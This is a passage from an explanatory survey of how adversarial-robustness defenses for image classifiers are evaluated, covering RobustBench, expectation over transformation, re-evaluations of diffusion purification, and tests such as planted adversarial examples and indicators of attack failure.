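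New attacks can also overfit to the defenses they are tested on. Researchers have often used just two well-known defenses, including the network of Mądry and colleagues. On that network's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 images, which is very weak evidence that one is better in general. RobustBench's collection of downloadable networks gives attack developers a broader set to test on.

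The maintainers, Croce and colleagues, describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, invite outside evaluations, and offer to add any attack that improves on the default. They have also said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack with fixed settings did consistently better with a similar amount of computation. The second column shows that they do accept outside evaluations, without which MeanSparse would still lead both tables. But these evaluations depend on volunteers, as RobustML did, and volunteers are much more likely to test a defense near the top than one in the middle.

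Papers also tend to quote the first column. The MeanSparse paper's abstract claims a record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, and a reader who doesn't check the leaderboard won't know about the 73.10% listed there. The AutoAttack score alone doesn't support a claim of progress for a network with any component beyond ordinary layers.

The ranking also gives little information about how much accuracy on clean pictures networks lose when they are made robust. RobustBench concentrates on robust networks, so *VanillaBench* was set up to compare them with ordinary ones. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has a single ordinary network, with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under attack, and its CIFAR-100 table has none. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust networks have come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks but remain well short of it, particularly on CIFAR-100.

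Finally, the leaderboard's rules exclude defenses that rely on randomness or on computation at test time. The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, and so is the leader in April 2026. That may be because nothing else works as well, but the leaderboard can't show whether one of the excluded defenses would do better.

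## Defenses that are random or compute at test time

RobustBench excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimization on each picture. A random classifier's answer and gradient vary from run to run. A classifier that runs a long computation on each picture usually has a gradient, but the attacker must calculate it backward through every step. Ordinary software keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory, and those of a long computation don't fit. Testers have often used approximate gradients instead, some so inaccurate that they made weak defenses look strong.

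### Expectation over transformation

Let $r$ stand for the random choices a defense makes on one run, and $L_r(x)$ for the loss on that run. An attacker who can't predict $r$ can still try to raise the average loss:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \sum_r P(r)\,L_r(x)$$

If the probabilities $P(r)$ don't depend on the picture, the gradient of this sum is the same weighted sum of gradients. The attacker can estimate it from $n$ runs with fresh random choices $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

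$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

This is the EOT estimate. For continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum. Tramèr and colleagues note that EOT began as a way to handle random transformations of the input but works for any random function.

The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. If the gradients from single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Suppose that for one brightness value the true average gradient is 1 and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the noise is roughly normal, PGD in $\ell_\infty$, which uses only the sign, moves that value in the right direction this often:

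| Runs averaged | Noise in the estimate | Chance of the right sign | Gradients for 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% | 100 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81% | 2,000 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 99% | 12,800 |

A few runs per step can still be enough if the attack takes many steps, because each step draws fresh random choices and some of the errors cancel. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured the noise for a CIFAR-10 picture and a defense based on a diffusion model. Repeated estimates disagreed much less as the number of runs rose to about 64, but more runs helped little after that. Earlier evaluations had typically used 10 to 20 runs.

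Even a noiseless average can mislead if the loss is a poor match for the attack's goal. For example, one perturbation might fool the classifier on every run, but narrowly, leaving the correct class a probability of 0.40. Its average cross-entropy is 0.92. Another might work on only half the runs, leaving the correct class a probability of 0.001 when it works and 0.95 when it doesn't. Its average cross-entropy is 3.48, so EOT with this loss would select the second perturbation. Minimizing the average probability of the correct class would select the first in this case, because its average is 0.40 and the second's is 0.48.

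### Deciding what counts as an error

A random classifier gets a perturbed picture wrong with some probability $p$, and the tester has to decide how to turn $p$ into a score. One choice is the expected error rate, which gives a robust accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\bigl(1-p(x_i+\delta)\bigr)$$

A stricter test counts the picture as lost if any of $k$ runs gets it wrong, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ when the runs are independent. A more lenient test for small $p$ counts it as lost only if most of the runs are wrong. The choice can change the result completely:

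| Error rate per run | At least one error in 20 runs | Most of 21 runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Practically 0% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| 60% | Practically 100% | 83% |

The 64% in the top row doesn't require an attack. If a randomized classifier gets an unaltered picture wrong 5% of the time, submitting that picture twenty times will probably produce at least one error. A score that counts any error in $k$ runs therefore needs a control with the same number of runs on the unaltered pictures, to separate errors the attacker caused from errors that would have happened anyway.

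The score that matters in practice depends on how often an attacker can try. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that judging a defense by one run underestimates the risk from resubmission. Kassis and colleagues contrast a login system that blocks the user after ten attempts with spam, where the sender can resubmit the same message indefinitely. A defender can reduce this risk by running the classifier many times and returning the most common answer, but this requires more computation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that how to treat randomness correctly is still under debate.

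Much of the disagreement would disappear if papers published an estimate of $p$ for each picture, because readers could then compute whichever score fits their situation. The estimate has to come from fresh runs, because an attack that stops at its first recorded error may have stopped on an unlucky draw, and the defense might classify the same picture correctly in the next hundred runs.

### Diffusion purification

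A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, put such a model in front of an ordinary classifier and called the defense DiffPure. It first mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

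The time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise. DiffPure used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which with the usual noise schedule keeps about 95% of the picture's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, which are also random, and the classifier labels the result.

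Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures closer together. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular picture, and enough noise to hide every perturbation may also hide the object. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the defense works at a given $t^*$.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, averaging 20 runs per gradient. The adjoint method saved memory by solving a second equation to compute the gradient instead of storing the 100 purification steps. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 40.93% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier.

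When they replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also have raised doubts, because an attack that works poorly against randomness would produce the same pattern.

**Approximate gradients.** Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted the gradients from the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. A graphics card with 40 GB of memory could hold at most 20 denoising steps, so they computed gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting images on the real defense.

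Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. Only the gradient method differed, so the adjoint method had hidden more than 27 points of vulnerability. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left accuracy at 63.60%, so they recommend PGD with EOT for these defenses. One likely reason for the gap is that Auto-PGD checks whether the loss has risen, and a random classifier's loss can rise by chance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also questions the use of AutoAttack on these defenses and mentions cases in which AutoAttack's version for random models did worse than the standard one.

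Attacks with better gradients also reversed some conclusions about design. GDMP, a related purifier, guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim found about 75% accuracy with or without this guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with another. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining DiffPure with adversarial training works better than using either alone. In Lee and Kim's test, an adversarially trained network had 69.03% accuracy under attack by itself and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier.

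Other researchers reached similar figures with different attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at each denoising step, lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%.

**Errors in supposedly exact gradients.** Later testers avoided the memory problem with checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step. To compute the gradient, it works backward through the steps, recomputing each one, taking the gradient through it and discarding the intermediate values. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined.

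One mistake was a rounding error. The denoising software and the checkpointing code represented time in slightly different ways, so the recomputed steps drifted from the original ones. On a test picture at DiffPure's usual setting, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. Another affected guided purifiers such as GDMP, which use the input both as the starting point and as the guide. Existing code ignored the input's influence through the guide.

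That omission greatly inflated the reported robustness of MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradient restored, robust accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs, and only 2.73% of the images were classified correctly in every run. The tester's software caused this gradient masking, not a flat or broken region in the defense itself.

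The evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ in several ways, including the number of images. Nie and colleagues used 512, as did Lee and Kim, while Kassis and colleagues used 256.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Gradient | EOT samples | Picture counts as lost if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint | 20 | One final run is wrong | 70.64% |
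| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | 20 | One final run is wrong | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | 128 | One final run is wrong | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | 10 | Any of 20 final runs is wrong | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | 10 | Any of 10 runs is wrong at any attack step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | 10 | Most of 10 runs are wrong | 39.45% |
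| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | 128 | Most of 128 runs are wrong | 47.72% |

When a single final run decides whether an attack succeeded, the attack with corrected gradients did no better than the one with Lee and Kim's surrogate, although it needed only 10 steps instead of 200. Much of the further fall to 17.19% comes from the stricter definition of an error. Correct gradients still matter when the definition is the same. Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 final runs misclassified the image, Liu and colleagues had reported 56.25% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and Kassis and colleagues got 30.86%.

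Interpreting the 17.19% requires the control described above. Kassis and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of 89.06% from one run per picture, but under attack they ran each picture ten times at each of up to 100 steps. Some unaltered pictures would also fail at least once in a thousand runs. The 47.72% is more informative about the perturbations, because a majority of 128 runs is seldom wrong by chance. With 256 pictures, its margin of error is about 6 points either way. DiffPure is therefore roughly level with the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and needs only one pass per picture.

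On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim's attack had left DiffPure with 38.71% accuracy, close to the original claim, but they could run only 20 steps. An attack with 100 steps and exact gradients left DiffPure with 29.69% on a different classifier, by majority vote over eight runs. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for that classifier.

Wang and colleagues object to averaging gradients over all runs. They argue that a picture may be easy to break on some runs and hard on others, and that the hard runs pull the average in a useless direction. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues repeated it with corrected gradients and concluded that it was no better than plain averaging. Their results depend on the definition of an error, however, because an attacker can ignore the hard runs only when one wrong answer is enough. When a wrong answer on any of ten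 runs counted as an error, the selective attack left DiffPure with 10.16% accuracy, against 17.19% for averaging. Under a majority vote, the two attacks were about equal on DiffPure, and the selective attack was clearly worse on GDMP, leaving 25.39% against 16.80%.

Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that they say refutes the theory behind diffusion purification. It shows that an attacker who follows the averaged gradient changes the distribution of purified pictures, because the denoising network responds to its input like any other network. This explains why the gradient gives the attack a sound direction. The theorem doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists within 8/255, so the evidence against these defenses comes from the experiments.

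**Attacks outside the budget.** Purification with a majority vote resists many small changes to individual pixels because the added noise masks them. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that changes neighboring pixels together, using smoothing filters adjusted for each picture. The changes must stay below a threshold on LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two pictures look, but they have no $\ell_\infty$ limit. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, with predictions decided by majority vote over 128 runs, and to 0% on ImageNet.

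The claim about 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ doesn't cover these images, but Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as a defense against threats unseen in training, and the result is strong evidence against that. It doesn't support adversarial training either, because accuracy was only 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure.

Among newer purifiers, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) varies the noise from image to image and follows Lee and Kim's evaluation recipe of PGD, 20 EOT samples and surrogate gradients. This recipe may overstate robustness by a few points, since Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure with a majority vote over ten runs had 43.75% accuracy under attack with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the low-frequency attack, compared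 with 0.0% for a version of DiffPure. The attack barely worked on TARO, which could reflect either a strong defense or a poor gradient. The defense's developers ran this test themselves and averaged 20 runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on this dataset.

### Defenses that adapt to each picture

Purification belongs to a wider family called adaptive test-time defenses. ("Adaptive" here describes the defense and is unrelated to adaptive attacks.) *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides the family by what the defense changes. Input purification changes the image before an ordinary, static network classifies it. Model adaptation instead adjusts the network's weights or internal values to suit the image. Both types usually involve a repeated calculation, and many of these defenses also use a second network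 or random noise.

Croce and colleagues chose an attack to suit each of nine such defenses. They mostly used Auto-PGD, adding BPDA or EOT where necessary. They also transferred adversarial examples from the static network and, in one case, ran RayS, which needs only the predicted label. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 in the second row. "Time" is how long the defense takes to classify an image, relative to the static network.

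| Defense | Attack | Time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | Transfer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Correction of internal values | Auto-PGD, BPDA | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Purification with added noise | Transfer, BPDA, EOT | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Purification with a hand-made objective | RayS | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
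| Purification with a self-supervised objective | Auto-PGD, BPDA | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification in a single gradient step | Auto-PGD | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purification with an auxiliary network | Auto-PGD, BPDA | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purification with extra pictures | Auto-PGD, BPDA, EOT | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification with a generative model | Auto-PGD, EOT | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

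All nine papers overstated their results. Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses significantly improves on static ones and that four weaken the network they are meant to protect. The first conclusion is right if "static ones" means adversarially trained networks. The generative purifier in the last row raised its static network's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better with far less computation. Lee and Kim later independently measured 33.48% for the same defense.

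The evidence of harm is weaker, because three of the four losses are only 1 to 2 points and the defended and static networks faced different attacks. The fourth loss, for the purifier with an auxiliary network, is 5.5 points. Still, a defense that makes classification 40 or 400 times slower has to show a gain, and none of the five that started from a clearly robust network did.

The neural ODE defense's developers had tried a reasonable attack, transferring AutoAttack's examples from the static network, but most of the transferred pictures were unaltered. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it can't fool a network, and the static network was robust enough to withstand it on most pictures. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the network misclassifies a picture, so the examples it does find may be misclassified by too small a margin to transfer. Croce and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on every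 picture to push the static network's loss as high as possible. On the same 1,000 pictures, the defense's accuracy was 60.9% against the AutoAttack transfer and 52.2% against the Auto-PGD transfer.

Some evaluations of defenses that combine randomness with optimization fixed the random seed to see which of the two caused the apparent gain in robustness. If accuracy under attack collapses once the seed is fixed, the optimization was contributing little. The tester then has to find out whether the randomness removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find.

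### The cost of an attack

All of these defenses make attacks slow, and a defender could argue that this is useful in itself, because an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial examples might give up. On an A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for one attack step on DiffPure with ten EOT samples. A full attack of 100 steps takes 28 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with seconds or less for an undefended network.

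The defender also spends computing time on every picture, including the harmless ones. Purifying 128 copies at once took 26.5 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds each. At that rate, purifying about 8,200 pictures takes as long as the 28 minutes for one attack. A service that receives more ordinary pictures than that for each one under attack spends more computing time on the defense than its attackers spend on breaking it. The attacker can also prepare the attack in advance, so the time it takes gives no protection when the picture is submitted.

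The heavy computation these attacks need also makes the published accuracy less trustworthy. At about 28 minutes per picture, attacking the 10,000 pictures of the CIFAR-10 test set would take one graphics card 197 days. Testers have therefore used samples of 256 or 512 pictures, fewer attack steps and cruder gradients. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, acknowledges that a reliable test takes a lot of computation but argues that it is worth doing to avoid a false sense of security.

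Athalye and colleagues argue that attack time should not count as robustness, and their view is the better one for a score meant to measure robust accuracy. Attack time can still matter to someone deciding whether to deploy a system, so papers should report it beside the accuracy, with the hardware and the number of gradient computations. It can also drop sharply without any change to the defense. Kassis and colleagues made each EOT gradient up to 41 times faster by processing 128 random runs together instead of one after another.

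## Tests that show whether an attack has failed

When a defense keeps 70% accuracy under attack, the surest way to show that the attack was at fault is to build a better one. Kassis and colleagues did this for diffusion purifiers, which took skill and a lot of computation. Some easier tests examine the attack itself. They can show that a reported accuracy isn't trustworthy, but they can't measure the defense's true robust accuracy.

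### Basic checks

Some results show that an attack has failed, whatever the classifier, because a working attack can't produce them. Athalye and colleagues published five of these warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist in 2019.

Accuracy under attack must fall to zero as the budget grows without limit, because the attacker can replace the picture with one that the classifier puts in another class. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in $\ell_\infty$, accuracy under attack can be at most 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, because the attacker can turn every picture the same gray. On MNIST, at least half the digits have a picture of some other digit within an $\ell_2$ distance of 9, so robustness beyond that distance is also impossible. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The curve should never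 rise, since an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still use every change that fits within 4/255.

Extra steps and restarts should eventually stop lowering accuracy. If doubling the number of steps still lowers it, the attack had not converged. At 8/255, with steps of one brightness level, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or at most 1,000 steps, though one published case took a million. Carlini and colleagues also advise trying ten or more random starting points. Stopping early is hard to justify, because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. However, accuracy that stays flat as steps increase is only weak evidence that the attack worked. Against a filter that rounds brightness values, PGD never moves from its starting point, so accuracy is the same after 100 steps as after 100,000.

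Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can use either kind. RobustBench uses this check for its warning flag. Carlini and colleagues compare the attacks image by image and look for patterns among the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Even random noise is a useful comparison, and they suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is less informative for randomized defenses, which also hamper gradient-free attacks.

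PGD should also beat FGSM, because an iterative attack could take FGSM's single step first and then improve on it.

These checks could have stopped a recent paper from misleading readers. The paper presented SABRE, a filter in front of an adversarially trained network, at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the SABRE paper reported 92.66% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and that FGSM was more effective than 100 steps of PGD. On speech recordings, it reported 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper, and told it where to look. GPT-4 identified both the $\varepsilon = 0.5$ result and the speech result as suspicious.

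The cause was one line of evaluation code, which used BPDA to replace the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. The filter was already differentiable, and its own gradient was far more useful. Without that line, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%. The developers then released three more versions. The second rounded brightness values with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples, and the third rounded them in a way that made the gradient zero. Carlini again reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% against both. On MNIST, where the second version rounded every value to black or white, his attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but a 2017 paper had reported 13% for that rounding alone. Against the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of every step, which reduced accuracy to 4%. The basic checks had shown that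 something was wrong, but he had to read the code to find the cause.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every item. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that their signs might miss some masked gradients. Defense papers have used the checks as proof anyway. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for instance, presents several of them as evidence that its method doesn't rely on gradient masking.

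*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight more papers that do this and gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and, according to its original paper, shows none of the five warning signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. After ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the network without noise had 50.94% accuracy and one with noisy weights had 60.60%. When PGD averaged each gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. All 16 noisy networks in the study, including six transformers trained on the full set of 1,000 classes, were less accurate than their noise-free baselines under PGD with averaging.

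The noise had weakened PGD without stopping it. Gradients from single runs still pointed roughly the right way, so PGD beat FGSM as it should, and nothing looked wrong. The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD results for their own networks and rely on the original paper for the remaining checks. It is still good evidence that the list can miss an attack that only partly fails.

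### Planting an adversarial example

The basic checks wait for an attack to produce an impossible result. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that they know has a solution. They keep nearly all of the defended network and replace only its last layer. For each test picture $x$, the procedure is as follows:

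1. Draw 999 random points from inside the permitted box around $x$, and one from a corner of the box, where every brightness value has changed by the full $\varepsilon$.
2. Pass all the points and $x$ itself through the network as far as its last layer, and record the features that reach it.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for $x$ and the 999 inner points and the other for the corner point. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
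4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the network. The corner point is now an adversarial example for $x$, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label.
5. Run the original attack on $x$ and record whether it finds any point in the corner point's class.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 pictures and set the pass mark at 0.95. They rescaled the new layer's weights so that its logits covered the same range as the original layer's, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

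The tester can make the test easier or harder by moving the boundary between the two classes. Suppose the new layer gives the inner points scores of at most 2 and the corner point a score of 5. Any threshold between 2 and 5 separates them. With a threshold of 2.1, many points in the box may count as adversarial, and random search may be enough to find one. With a threshold of 4.997, an attack has to find a point that scores very close to 5. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also report how often random search succeeds, because an attack that does no better than random search is weak even if its success rate is high.

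Making the test harder separated strong attacks from weak ones on a 2019 defense by Mustafa and colleagues. As the threshold moved toward the planted example, PGD and Auto-PGD found the example less often, while FAB still found it every time. On the real defense, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 8.16% for Auto-PGD and 32.32% for PGD.

When a defense includes a detector, an attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. In the regular test, the detector accepts the planted example. If the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task, however, an attack that ignores it could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which an attack must also pass. In this test, the detector rejects the planted example, and the attack has to find a point that gets rejected.

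Of thirteen published evaluations that had overstated robustness, eleven failed the test. Nine of those eleven concerned defenses that other researchers had already broken, including thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and The Odds are Odd. The other two defenses had no known break, so failing the test was the first sign that their evaluations were flawed.

One of them was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its code did not freeze the network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale internal values using averages over many pictures, so the network's behavior changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and accuracy on the real task fell to 1% or less.

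The other was ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack did not target the detector, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack also matched the features of an ordinary picture, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done against The Odds are Odd. It scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack on EMPIR, the voting ensemble of three networks, tried to move each picture away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this mistake, because its two-class network always classifies the starting picture correctly. The second evaluation was of Feature Scattering, a variant of adversarial training. Random search found planted examples on more than 75%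 of the pictures, so the test was too easy, and using 9,999 inner points instead of 999 didn't solve the problem.

An attack can fail a test and still break the defense. In four cases, the stronger attack that had broken the defense also scored below 0.95. One was the attack on Mixup Inference, which Tramèr and colleagues had stopped early, but its adversarial examples are still valid.

### Indicators of attack failure

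*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022) describes six ways an attack can fail and suggests a remedy for each. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues detect these failures by monitoring the attack's gradients and loss as it runs, because a low test score doesn't identify the fault.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
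| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more close to the picture | EOT, or averaging over random perturbations |
| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving near the end | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a simplified version of the defense but not the real one | Attack the complete defense |
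| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss at the picture, $L_0$, and at $s = 100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. The indicator averages the relative differences and caps the result at 1:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

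According to the appendix of *Indicators of Attack Failure*, $V$ averaged 0.41 for k-Winners-Take-All and 1.00 for a defense that randomly transforms the image, but at most about 0.03 for the other models. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore have given the same result.

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss found by step $i$ of $n$. Pintor and colleagues define the loss so that lower values are better for the attacker, and they measure how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

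$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

If the best loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 0.4/8, or 5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps.

Silent success is a programming error in which an attack returns its last point even though an earlier one fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The error rarely matters on a smooth network, but it affected 23% of the images on k-Winners-Take-All, where the loss jumps up and down.

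The tester computes the first two indicators on ten pictures before running the attack, and the next three after it. If none of these reveals a fault but the attack still fails, the tester removes the budget and tries again. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defenses this way, using 100 pictures for each. The last two columns show the results of Auto-PGD with its usual settings, one column for each of two losses.

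| Defense | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original accuracy | After remedies | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable, unconstrained | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable, silent, incomplete, unconstrained | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable, silent, incomplete | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
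| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete, unconstrained | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | Incomplete, transfer, unconstrained | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | Transfer | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete, unconstrained | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Six of the seven defenses were known to have flawed evaluations, which made them easy cases. The seventh, a detector called Deep Neural Rejection, had not been broken before. The original attack on it used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so the steps were too small, and the attack sometimes got stuck in the detector's class for rejected pictures. Two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators.

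After the repairs, two of the indicators still triggered for some pictures on k-Winners-Take-All, where accuracy was 9%. This suggested that a stronger attack would lower accuracy further. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which averaged ten times as many gradients per step, had already done so.

The sixth indicator is less reliable. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more recent defenses, found that the unconstrained attack failed on some images for each defense, and called all six evaluations unreliable. But five of the six are adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, and nobody has lowered the AutoAttack score of ordinary networks of that kind by more than 0.13 points. So the warnings for these five were probably false alarms about the bounded attack. An attack without a budget can enter flat regions that it would never reach within 8/255.

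The sixth defense, by Stutz and colleagues, looks more suspicious. It kept 90% accuracy, and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten pictures, while it failed on only two to five for the other defenses. The rule for reporting this indicator treats one failure in ten the same as ten in ten. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also criticizes checklists because most of their tests give only a yes or a no, and it proposes graded measures of masking.

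### How much a pass is worth

Zimmermann and colleagues describe their test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a sound evaluation. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which help fix known bugs but can't show that a program has none. Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. If flawed evaluations generally passed at that rate, sound ones always passed, and only one evaluation in five were sound, then only about 62% of those that passed would be sound. This is a rough illustration, because the thirteen were not a random sample.

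A pass is also weaker evidence of a good attack when developers can adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time. This avoids rejecting a good attack because the planted example was too hard to find, but it also lets developers ease the test until a weak attack passes. To guard against this, the attack must do substantially better than random search, though there is no fixed threshold for "substantially."

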